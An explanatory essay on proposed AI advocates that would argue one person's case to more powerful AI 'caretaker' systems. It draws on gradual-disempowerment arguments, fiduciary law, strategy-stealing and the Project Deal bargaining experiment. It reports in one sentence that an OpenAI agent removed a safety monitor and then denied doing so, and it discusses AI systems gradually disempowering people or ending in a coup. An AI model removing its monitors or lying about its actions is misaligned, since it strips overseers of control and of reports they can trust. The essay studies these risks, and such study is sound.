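# AI advocates for humans, independent of the AI systems that care for them

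## People in the care of AI systems and the idea of an advocate

An AI advocate is a proposed AI system that would take one person's side and argue their case to more powerful AI systems. The proposal is meant for a future in which AI systems assign housing, choose medical treatment, pay out incomes and settle legal disputes, all more competently than any human official. People live on what these systems provide. Nobody needs their labour, their votes change little, and they could not win a fight against the systems. Someone who dislikes a decision can do little except complain.

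A *caretaker* is an AI system, or group of systems, that controls what a person depends on and is more powerful than any human. The term does not imply malice, and a caretaker may provide housing, for example, better than any office people have dealt with before. An *advocate* acts on behalf of a person or body, called its *principal*. *Enforcement* is making another party comply, by force, law, payment or the withdrawal of something it needs. Strikes and court orders backed by bailiffs count as enforcement, but persuasion alone, such as a well-argued letter, does not.

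The people building the most capable AI systems already disagree about how much authority to hand over. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect humanity to pass authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but he called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes a reply in which Amodei wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". All of them treat the handover as something people would choose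 or refuse, but it might also happen without anyone choosing it.

### How people could lose their leverage

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and co-authors made that argument in January 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which also appeared as a conference paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of economies, states and cultures even if no AI ever seized power.

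Institutions serve people partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think this arrangement has been stable only because economies, states and cultures could not run without human participation. David Duvenaud, a co-author and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

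Jobs are the first thing people lose to AI. Once AI surgeons outperform human ones, a hospital that still uses human surgeons endangers patients and loses business to hospitals that switch. Economists usually reply that there will always be some wage at which a person is worth hiring. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but answers that firms do not want to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, because dealing with a slow and unreliable worker has its own costs, which can exceed the value of the work.

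A government that lives on taxes from AI profits no longer depends on its citizens' labour, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Citizens who live on state payments have both the time and the motive to campaign for larger ones, and Duvenaud expects governments to find this intolerable and restrict it. Elections might survive, but people could vote in them without deciding anything. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes how this could happen through "agenda control", in which AI shapes all the options that people then choose among.

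Culture is the least settled part of the argument. Groups whose customs served them badly used to fail or get absorbed, and Duvenaud thinks wealth and a single global culture have already weakened that check. AI systems that produce culture and pass it to one another could then develop norms that have little to do with what is good for people. The changes also reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on influencing policy and opinion, which makes it harder to use the law to protect human work.

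Every AI in this scenario may do exactly what its operator wants. Duvenaud compares this to clickbait today. Viewers regret watching it and producers know what they are making, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses the audience. Giving each producer a perfectly obedient AI would not change that.

Duvenaud answers the objection that people will own the AI systems, and so receive the profits, by pointing to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which held the land and the political connections and still captured little of the new wealth. He admits that he cannot conclusively explain why humans could not go on collecting a small rent forever. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a more basic criticism of this family of scenarios, which is that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose ground. This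 criticism seems fair, because the argument identifies pressures, but we can only guess how far people would push back while they still could. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a gradual weakening that ends in some faster loss of control, such as a coup.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving people as permanently disempowered when they have lost influence over the decisions that matter and will never regain a realistic means of restoring it. To keep influence, people do not need to supervise every action an AI takes, but they do need to be able to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI.

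An advocate is mainly a tool for challenging decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues devote one line of their remedies to developing "AI delegates who can advocate for people's interest with high fidelity" and who could keep up with the competition that is pushing humans out. They do not offer this as a solution, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Kulveit later argued in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that personal delegates would help only marginally.

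### A woman and her home

Suppose a woman of eighty has lived in the same house for forty years. The caretaker that runs housing in her region needs the land and plans to move her to a warm apartment close to a clinic, but she wants to stay. Nobody has lied to her or threatened her, and the caretaker predicts, from the records of many people it has moved before, that she will be as content in the apartment as she is now.

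Duvenaud described something close to this to the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin. He imagines living very comfortably with his family on an acre of land, outside the economy, until the rest of society comes to regard the acre as "criminally decadent". The same land and energy could run millions of virtual beings, whom many might consider more deserving. In his account, the danger comes after a long comfortable period, when growth has made some basic resource scarce again.

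An advocate for the woman would begin by learning what she wants and why. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, gives a reason to think the caretaker will not already know. He borrows the urban planner Alain Bertaud's point that planners cannot know why households choose a particular place to live. Her reasons may be a neighbour, a grave within walking distance, or the fact that she can find the bathroom in the dark. An advocate that has talked with her for years could know these things and explain them in terms a caretaker can weigh.

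Even learning her wishes involves a choice between two kinds of representation. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes an AI delegate, which votes as the person would vote, from an AI trustee, which pursues the person's interests as it judges them. A delegate would argue that she should stay because she says she wants to, while a trustee might consider the stairs and the distance to the clinic and agree with the caretaker.

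Next, the advocate would ask for the caretaker's real reasons. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which considers AI that explains official decisions to the people they affect, warns against explanations that an agency writes after the decision to discourage appeals. If the caretaker chose her plot because it was the cheapest to clear, an explanation about her access to medical care would not help her.

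The advocate then checks how many of the people in the caretaker's records were over seventy-five, whether the caretaker asked them how they felt or counted the absence of complaints as contentment, and what became of those who died in the first year. A human lawyer could think of these questions and still be unable to answer them. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) points out that a harmed person's legal representative may be unable to audit an AI system or make sense of the raw audit data. This is the main reason for wanting the advocate to be an AI.

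Once it has the answers, the advocate would object. It might argue that the prediction is wrong, or that even a correct prediction doesn't settle the matter, because a person can be content in a place she never agreed to go to. If the caretaker doesn't change its decision, the advocate would appeal to whatever can review it, whether that is another AI system, a panel of people, or a court, if courts still operate. An advocate also has to recommend whether to appeal. The explanatory tool in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would not do this, though it would tell a claimant about deadlines and useful evidence.

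Finally, it would tell others, since twenty households on the same road may have received the same notice, and comparing their cases could show that what looked like one household's bad luck was a recurring flaw. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses public submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework and finds a similar idea. Several submitters asked for class actions, arguing that an AI system tends to harm people as members of a group. Others wanted third parties to be able to contest a decision for someone who lacks the ability or money to do so. Only a couple considered using another AI system to contest decisions.

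None of these steps gives the advocate the power to stop the caretaker. If the caretaker reads everything the advocate sends and moves her anyway, the advocate can do nothing more on its own.

### Independence of interest and independence of error

Her advocate is worth having only if it is independent of the caretaker in two separate ways. *Independence of interest* means that the advocate gains nothing by siding with the caretaker and loses nothing by opposing it. *Independence of error* means that the advocate is no more likely to be wrong when the caretaker is wrong than when it is right.

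Suppose the advocate comes from a different developer than the caretaker, learned from different data, and immediately sees that the caretaker's records undercount unhappy people. But the company that runs the advocate rents its computers from the caretaker, and clients who cause trouble get lower priority. So the advocate sends a mild letter and doesn't pursue the matter. Its errors are independent of the caretaker's, but it still has an interest in keeping the caretaker satisfied. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms or advertisers whose objectives an agent may also serve while it works for its user, and the caretaker has a similar role here.

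Now suppose the advocate has no obligations to the caretaker and acts only in her interest, but both systems learned from the same records, in which an old person who stops complaining counts as content. The advocate carefully checks the prediction that she will be happy in the apartment and honestly tells her it is sound. It can't detect the mistake because it learned from the same records.

An advocate's overall accuracy can hide this second failure. For example, a caretaker might plan 1,000 removals, 100 of them wrong, and an advocate might judge 90 per cent of the 1,000 correctly. If the advocate's 100 errors are independent of the caretaker's, about 10 of them fall among the wrong removals, and it catches about 90 of the wrong removals. If 80 of its errors fall there, it catches only 20.

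Shared errors are a concern because of how developers make language models, the systems on which most present-day AI agents run. A developer starts with a large network of adjustable numbers and a vast collection of text. The network predicts the next fragment of text, and a training program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the numbers to make that fragment slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of fragments produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any kind of writing but has no settled character or job. To give it these, the developer shows it examples of good answers, then sets it tasks and reinforces the attempts that people, other models or automatic tests score highly. One base model can become a tutor, a programmer or, in principle, both the caretaker and the advocate. Developers also use *distillation*, training one model on another's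 outputs, so that a small, cheap model acquires much of a large one's ability and possibly some of its faults. The chain of models and data from which a model descends is its *training lineage*. Krier expects a great variety of specialised agents, many of them compressed or distilled from "a few common foundational ancestors". If he is right, two AI systems with different names and owners could still share much of their training lineage.

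### Published proposals

Nobody appears to have published a complete design for such an advocate, specifying who builds and trains it, how it stays independent of the caretaker in both senses, and what happens when the caretaker refuses, but the basic idea has been published. *Personal AI as an Interface to ASI* (2025), an unsigned blog post, proposes a personal AI between each human and a superintelligence to translate and to scrutinise decisions on that person's behalf. The post only sketches the idea, and it assumes the superintelligence is already broadly on humanity's side. A reader's comment under Kulveit's post outlines a government-run version, in which every citizen receives an equally powerful AI and the AIs debate under set rules, as in a parliament.

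Most of the detailed work concerns neighbouring problems. In commerce, Consumer Reports' *Meet Your Loyal AI Defender* imagines an agent that protects a shopper before and after a purchase, and Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisions AI agents as "our faithful representatives" that negotiate and verify on people's behalf. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests how user-owned agents bargain under institutional pressure. In public life, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests sending agents that know their users' preferences to local government proceedings that people have no time to attend. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes Habermolt, a working public platform that Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built in 2026, on which AI representatives deliberate for their users. *Guardian Angels* addresses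 how to engineer a personal model that keeps learning while in use and asks its principal for corrections.

Krier's essay comes closest to a full picture. In it, everyone has a "personal advocate", a fiduciary (someone bound to act with loyalty and care for another) that knows the person it represents well and bargains with millions of other agents. A developer who wants to build on a street must find the price at which the homeowners would agree, and residents facing a polluting factory can form a coalition almost instantly. Poor people would get an advocate through vouchers or a basic allowance of computing power. In that world, the eighty-year-old woman could set her own price or refuse to sell.

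But her refusal would hold only if a state enforced it. Krier says explicitly that the state must define property rights and enforce contracts, and that the negotiations would be meaningless otherwise. He also concedes the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that no outsider can enforce a bargain with the sovereign itself, which can always go back on its word. As countermeasures, Krier proposes public records, which make expropriation more embarrassing, and automated auditing of officials. Both depend on officials having something to fear from exposure, and a caretaker that no longer needs anything from the people it houses may have nothing to fear.

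## What loyalty to one person would require of an AI

A caretaker with nothing to fear might still listen to an advocate, but this helps the woman only if the advocate is on her side. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) define an AI system as loyal if its designers have minimised its conflicts of interest and made the remaining ones visible, and if it puts its user's interests first. By this definition, loyalty comes in degrees and depends on both how developers build a system and how it behaves.

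An advocate has a conflict of interest when another interest or duty gives it a reason to act against the user's interests. Independence of interest rules out only the conflicts that involve the caretaker. An advocate that owes the caretaker nothing could still recommend a removal firm because the firm pays the advocate's developer a commission.

Aguirre and colleagues want designers to eliminate clear conflicts, because disclosure alone does little. Companies often bury disclosures in terms of use that nobody reads. Where the law forbids that, they show so many notices that people dismiss them all, as happened with privacy notices in Europe. Aguirre and colleagues also want users or auditors to be able to see which goals a system pursues. They expect an AI to be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. This assumes that training leaves a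 model with no such interests, which may be wrong.

In a later handbook chapter, *AI Loyalty by Design*, Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues (2021) ask "for whom does an AI system work?" A system can appear to work only for its user while also serving shadow principals, such as the company that built it. They call for high loyalty only where it is appropriate. An advocate should be loyal to the one person it represents, but a caretaker that divides housing among thousands of people should not be loyal to any one of them.

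Lawyers distinguish loyalty from care, which means competence and diligence. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) translates care into robustness, meaning that the system performs reliably, and loyalty into sharing the goals of the person it serves. If an advocate misses an appeal deadline, the woman loses her house whatever the reason. Missing it by mistake is a failure of care, while letting it pass to please the caretaker is a failure of loyalty.

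### Designing an advocate for the woman

In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) turn fiduciary law into a procedure for designing or auditing an AI system. The procedure's six steps are context, identification, assessment, aggregation, loyalty and care. They wrote it for companies that already owe fiduciary duties, and warn that following it is "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for complying with the law.

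Nobody is a fiduciary for all purposes, so the designer first has to settle the context, meaning what the advocate is for, who the parties are and who may learn what. Suppose the woman tells her advocate that she fell on the stairs last winter. If this reaches the caretaker, which is deciding whether she can go on living there, it becomes evidence against her. A narrow context also limits the advocate's power, since a housing advocate does not need to manage her savings.

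Identification means deciding who the principal is. Here it is the mother, even if her daughter set up the advocate and would worry less if her mother lived next to a clinic. Benthall and Shekman describe a medical AI that serves the best interests of patients while simply obeying the staff who operate it. The daughter could likewise book appointments through the advocate without gaining any say over which side it takes.

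Assessment, working out what is in the woman's interest, is harder. An AI could infer her goals from what she does, but many different goals fit the same behaviour. She climbs the stairs every night, perhaps because she loves the bedroom or because no bed fits downstairs. Asking her is more direct, but people answer differently when a question stresses a loss instead of a gain. "Would you like a warm apartment near the clinic?" and "Would you give up your house?" describe the same move. Surveys of well-being avoid this problem, but the answers may reflect much that has nothing to do with housing.

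The advocate also has to weigh the near future against the distant one. Suppose that staying is worth 10 points a year to her for four years and then, as the stairs get harder, 2 points a year for six more, while moving to the apartment is worth 7 points in each of the ten years. If each year counts 70 per cent as much as the year before, staying is worth about 26.7 points in total and moving 22.7. At 95 per cent, staying is worth 45.7 and moving 56.2. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary might learn a person's goals and then advise her as though she were more patient, as an investment adviser does with a client who saves too little. But a woman of eighty may have good reasons to care most about the next four years, and an advocate that corrected her would be arguing the caretaker's side.

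The law sometimes avoids these difficulties by setting a standard. Under the American prudent investor rule, a trustee serves beneficiaries by investing according to modern portfolio theory, and need not sell shares because a beneficiary objects to a company's politics. A similar rule for housing might presume that a prudent tenant prefers warmth, few stairs and a nearby clinic. That rule would decide the woman's case before her advocate said anything. Benthall and Shekman concede that such standards can lead designers to ignore real differences between people.

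If the advocate also acts for the other households on her road, it has to combine their preferences. Suppose they rank three redevelopment plans. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that picks one winner from ranked ballots either lets a single voter decide, limits the outcome to two options, or can reward insincere voting. Benthall and Shekman mention approval voting, where each household marks every plan it could accept, as less open to manipulation. Fiduciary law also requires the advocate to be impartial, but it allows unequal results as long as neither self-interest nor favouritism produced them. An advocate for the whole road could therefore agree to terms under which the woman loses her house without being disloyal to anyone. If she wants an advocate that takes only her side, she needs one that represents no one else in the dispute.

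For the loyalty step, Benthall and Shekman combine a general rule against conflicts with specific duties, such as disclosing relevant facts to the principal and keeping her confidences. The advocate needs the specific duties because it works from an approximation of her interests, and an omission can seriously harm her. An advocate whose only goal was to keep her in the house might succeed by letting the caretaker clear every other house on the road, even though her neighbour was half the reason she wanted to stay. When an offer raises something the advocate has never discussed with her, it should ask her.

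Care requires the advocate to inform itself before it acts. Benthall and Shekman pay particular attention to *inductive bias*, the assumptions a learning system falls back on when it has little data. Whether the records should change the advocate's mind about her future contentment depends on the ratio

P(records | she will be content) / P(records | she will not be content).

If the records contain few people like her, the ratio is close to 1, and the prediction comes almost entirely from the system's starting assumption. A careful advocate would check that assumption and tell her how little evidence the records provide about her case.

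### Who would owe the duty

In the Stanford University policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose placing the duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. A duty on the agent itself would be unenforceable, because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment.

They propose at least four obligations. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and could not let it steer users towards the companies' own products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. Companies would also need users' informed consent to use their data for anything except carrying out their instructions, and users' consent before the agent took some high-stakes actions. The rule on high-stakes actions could bar the woman's advocate from accepting a settlement without asking her. The limit on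 data use may protect her more, because it would stop the company running her advocate from selling the caretaker her private estimate of the lowest compensation she would take.

More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" that owe their users loyalty, care and confidentiality. Scholars debated the idea at length, but it never took hold in law. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that platforms lacked three things fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation by the user, and a vulnerability that comes from trust. Someone scrolling through a feed has not asked the company to do anything in particular for her. But companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages this kind of delegation and trust.

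By Marks's test, the doctrine would very clearly cover the woman's advocate. It might not cover the caretaker, the system with power over her, because she depends on it for nearly everything but may never have delegated anything to it.

Marks thinks courts can start applying these duties without new legislation. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt it, because the common law of agency requires the principal to exercise direct control over the agent's actions. They want Congress to impose the duty. A draft bill that Senator Mark Warner put forward for discussion in June 2026 would prohibit conduct that benefits the agent's side to the user's detriment, but its prospects are uncertain.

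### Hard cases

Suppose the woman wants to stay in her house, and her advocate comes to believe she would be better off in the apartment. The advocate would act as her delegate under fiduciary law's obedience model and as her trustee under the best-interests model. Benthall and Shekman prefer the best-interests model, since people cannot give complete instructions to systems they don't understand. Their example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. But that provider only guards against a slip, and the user still decides which messages to delete. Whether to live in her own house is a far weightier decision, and the woman has made it deliberately.

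Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, wants conversational agents to act as advisers rather than moral authorities. An adviser could warn someone about vaping and still answer questions about it, while refusing egregious requests. He would consider how severe and likely a harm is, and whether it falls on the user or on others. OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, revised in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that allows the model to raise consequences a user may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what the user will eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made".

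The case for deference is even stronger for an advocate, because the caretaker is already acting on a view of the woman's best interests. If the advocate does the same, neither system represents her wishes. The advocate should warn her plainly about the stairs and then argue for what she has decided.

The AI caretaker looking after a woman may have shaped what she wants. After two years of late repairs, a cancelled bus route and cheerful visits from people in a new building, she might tell her advocate that she wants to move there. This could happen without anyone planning it, since Benthall and Shekman point out that a system trained to maximise clicks can learn by itself to get people's uninformed consent. An obedient advocate would sign the papers, but one that overrode her would be openly taking the decision from her, which it suspects the caretaker of doing in secret.

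One useful test is whether the influence would still work if she knew about it. Boine repeats an example from the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards, in which the retailer Target learned that pregnant customers disliked coupons that revealed it had worked out they were pregnant. Target kept sending the coupons but hid them among irrelevant ones. Hartzog and Richards regard this as a clear breach of loyalty, although it had nothing to do with any duty of care. The woman's advocate could show her the repair history and what she said two years ago, press the caretaker to restore the bus, and ask her again in a few months whether she wants to go. If she still does, it should help her.

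This remedy is also risky, because an advocate that has talked with her every day for years has plenty of opportunity to constrain or manipulate her choices. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes AI tools that help people make decisions they would endorse, and warns of similar tools that do this instead, which it calls "fallen angels".

She might also ask the advocate to persuade the caretaker to take her neighbour's plot instead of hers. Aguirre and colleagues discuss a similar problem from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A man has accidentally arranged to have dinner with his wife on their anniversary and with a secretary-general who is flying in that evening. His loyal assistant solves the problem by delaying the plane. Russell would have the AI weigh the consequences for everyone. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a truly loyal assistant reflects its user's values,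 including the user's concern for other people. They would add a minimum weight for others' interests and some hard ethical limits, and they admit that the user's own values don't protect others if the user is a bad actor. The minimum weight and the limits come from outside the relationship, so they restrict loyalty rather than form part of it.

Within such limits, the advocate could argue that the woman's plot is the wrong one to take, without proposing her neighbour's instead. If it also represents the neighbour, it has a conflict of duty, in the terms of Boine's list of fiduciary rules, and should tell both of them about the conflict or stop representing one of them.

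Finally, she might ask the advocate to tell the caretaker that she has never fallen. Confidentiality lets the advocate keep quiet about her fall but not deny it. Erickson would let a fiduciary refuse illegal or highly unethical acts. The advocate also has a practical reason to refuse. The caretaker may have the clinic's records, and if it catches the advocate lying, it will discount what the advocate says about her and about everyone else the same system represents. Staying silent only for clients who have fallen can also reveal the fall, so the advocate would have to decline such questions for every client.

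### The advocate and the ombudsman

An *ombudsman* investigates complaints impartially and can recommend a remedy but usually cannot compel one. An AI ombudsman would owe the woman only a fair investigation. It might conclude that she should move, and that finding would leave her worse off than if she had never complained.

In return, the caretaker has more reason to believe an ombudsman's objections than an advocate's. Suppose again that the caretaker plans 1,000 removals, 100 of them wrong. If every household has an advocate and every advocate objects, the objections alone do not help the caretaker find the 100. If an ombudsman instead reviews all 1,000 and objects to 90 of the wrong removals and 90 of the 900 sound ones, half of its 180 objections are correct. An objection from the ombudsman therefore raises the chance that a removal is wrong from 10 per cent to 50 per cent.

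An advocate can earn some of this credibility without being disloyal. If it tells clients privately when their cases are weak, some will drop them, and the objections it sends will be stronger on average. It can also rely on evidence that the caretaker can check, such as the number of people over seventy-five in the records, which is equally strong whoever presents it.

The advocate and the ombudsman would also learn different things. A caretaker has more reason to show its files on other residents to a neutral ombudsman than to an advocate who will use whatever helps one client. The woman can safely tell her advocate about her fall and the lowest compensation she would accept, but an ombudsman might have to include the fall in its report. She would be best served by both, with the advocate preparing her case and the ombudsman checking it against the caretaker's files. Public ombudsmen often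 have a legal right to see an agency's files, but without an enforceable right, an ombudsman would see only what the caretaker chose to show.

### Whom present assistants serve

No leading AI developer offers an assistant whose first loyalty is to its user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the revised Model Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers who build products on the models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI calls "faithfulness to human intent" the foundation of the approach, but the user's intent ranks below the company's and the developer's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants models to follow this chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result.

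Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. But some of the company's aims have nothing to do with the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version in force a year earlier, listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals.

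Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules, but the two companies' orders of authority are similar. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic sets the outer limits on Claude's behavior. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does for their users but may not turn it against those users' basic interests.

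The woman's neighbour needs some of these limits, but they become a problem when the company that sets them also has a stake in the dispute. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's models must support oversight, correction and shutdown. If one developer supplied both the caretaker and the advocate, the advocate would have to accept correction from the company whose caretaker is seeking the woman's house.

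Published rules also describe what a developer intends, and models can depart from them. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. According to Constantin, the company disclosed a week before the revision that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Loyalty without courts

Human fiduciaries breach their duties too, and the law tries to deter them by making a breach expensive. Nobody can write down in advance everything a lawyer or trustee should do, so the duties are broad and a court reviews the conduct afterwards. A fiduciary who breaches them may have to pay substantial damages. Under the no-profit rule in Boine's list, a fiduciary also has to give up whatever it earned from a conflicted transaction.

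Genasci Smith and colleagues already doubt that private lawsuits can do this for ordinary consumer agents. The user usually can't see that the agent steered her towards a worse deal, and each loss is too small to be worth suing over. They would add mandatory incident reports and a public registry of agents, and both depend on a state that can compel companies.

The woman may have no such state behind her. The caretaker might run the courts or ignore them, and the company that built her advocate might depend on the caretaker for its computers. Suing the advocate would be pointless because it owns nothing. Its loyalty would then depend on how it tends to act when siding with the caretaker is easier and nobody can punish it. A developer can try to train it to stay loyal in those situations, but the woman would have to rely on that training without being able to check whether it had worked.

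## Whether a personal AI representative could protect someone

Even if the training worked, and the woman's advocate stayed on her side when nobody could punish it for switching, it would still be arguing with a caretaker more capable than itself. Researchers who share many of the same worries about AI disagree about how much a loyal AI could do for her then.

### Greenblatt's argument

In May 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a case for personal AI representatives in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. The "intelligence curse" is the fear that most people will lose their power once nobody needs their labour. Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on the post and called its contents quick guesses, but many later arguments about representatives start from it. A representative in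 his sense is an advocate with a wider job, since it also advises its principal and can invest their money. His reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone has an AI representative that is aligned with them, meaning that it pursues what they want.
2. The representative is competitive with the AI systems that work for other actors, such as companies and governments.
3. It arrives early, before people have lost their power.
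4. With its help, people can use their resources as effectively as the powerful use theirs, and can see in time when something is about to disempower them.
5. So most of the danger goes away.

Greenblatt thinks a representative should notice, for example, when shareholders no longer really control a company or when voters are about to lose control of a democracy. It should also tell people when they seem to be making a mistake by their own standards, unless they have asked it not to. He would pair representatives with greater public awareness of AI and with rules that let outside firms retrain the big companies' models.

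The fourth premise relies on strategy-stealing, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. "Stealing" here means copying. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with goals of its own could use to gain lasting influence, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching one. If the AI makes money by investing in chip factories, for example, an AI that serves people can buy the same shares and put the profits in their accounts. Suppose the AI with its own goals controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99 per cent, split into 99 groups with as many resources each as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, each ends up with as much influence as the AI, and humans together keep 99 per cent.

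On this argument, people keep their shares of influence but don't gain larger ones. If the woman owns a house and a small pension, perfect copying would leave her with the same tiny fraction of a much richer world, which might be plenty, but if she owns nothing, she would still have nothing. Group size also matters because some strategies work by favouring people who share one's values, and Christiano points out that a majority can copy such a strategy from a minority but not the other way around.

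Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The first, which he considers the most important, is that people might be able to build capable AI but not aligned AI. Several of the others would affect even a perfectly loyal advocate. Humans need food, air and a working ecosystem, so an opponent that needs none of these can make threats that humans can't return. If an AI serves a woman by doing "whatever she wants", an opponent can defeat it by changing what she wants. A reckless minority can threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, and a majority that wants to go on living can't copy that threat.

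People also spend most of their resources on living. If the AI with 1 per cent of resources puts all of it into gaining influence, and humans put in only a tenth of their 99 per cent, the AI supplies 1 part in 10.9 of the total effort. Its share of influence could then rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to plan with. He adds that a large coalition of humans can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it, but a single householder doesn't have that option.

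### Representatives of unequal ability

A commenter on Greenblatt's post disputes the premise that everyone would have a loyal representative. Somebody would have to train the representatives and pay for the computers they run on, including for people who can no longer earn anything, and the commenter expects those in power to take over the scheme. Another commenter replies that the powerful are not a single group and that some of them would have reasons to defend the scheme.

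Jan Kulveit's reply of June 2025, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, supposes that everyone has a loyal representative and questions whether it could be competitive. States and companies would have representatives too, and could spend far more on computing power. Kulveit compares this with suing a large company today. The company can hire better lawyers, but they are still human, so a clever opponent can sometimes win. That stops being true when a cheap model argues against the best model money can buy, and Kulveit would expect his own representative to lose. In a comment under Greenblatt's post, he imagined having one older model while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a newer one, and he expected those copies to talk his representative into whatever the government wanted.

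Kulveit thinks coordination would be a problem even if all the representatives were equally capable. A company can design its agents to share information and follow one plan, whereas personal representatives serve millions of people who want different things. Krier, by contrast, expects advocates to make coalitions easy to form. David Duvenaud, who sides with Kulveit but is not certain, thinks the disagreement depends on the factual question of whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve "as everyone gets smarter together". He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with its own superhuman diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, but they might also rush to make binding threats before the others do, and the states with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated agreement for fear that it hides a trap.

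Loyalty can make a representative less effective. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Wei Dai, who has written about AI alignment for many years, argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that plans freely, because people can't understand some of the best strategies well enough to approve them. Christiano answered that the user can ask for something broad, such as money and continued control over it, and leave the methods to the AI. That seems workable for the woman. Her advocate can defer to her about whether to keep the house and still choose how to argue for her decision, although she would have to trust it with steps she couldn't follow.

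People can test Kulveit's prediction that the cheaper model will lose, and he wrote that anyone who hopes for good from AI representatives should be extremely curious about the results. His group had to cut its experiments to almost nothing for lack of money, but others have since run some.

### What happens when unequal agents bargain

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real belongings on behalf of real people. In December 2025 the company's Claude model interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's answers became the instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system, and no human could step in. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In the one market whose deals the company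 honoured, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The company ran four such markets at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Nobody knew about this difference between the markets. Because the weaker model was assigned at random, Haiku's results can't be explained by its having represented worse hagglers or people with less desirable belongings. Many items sold in more than one market, so the researchers could compare prices for the same item.

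On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price ($12) or an eighth of the mean (about $20). People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The same buyer bought one seller's broken folding bike in two markets, paying $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so it did not make up for having the weaker model.

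Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as fair. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

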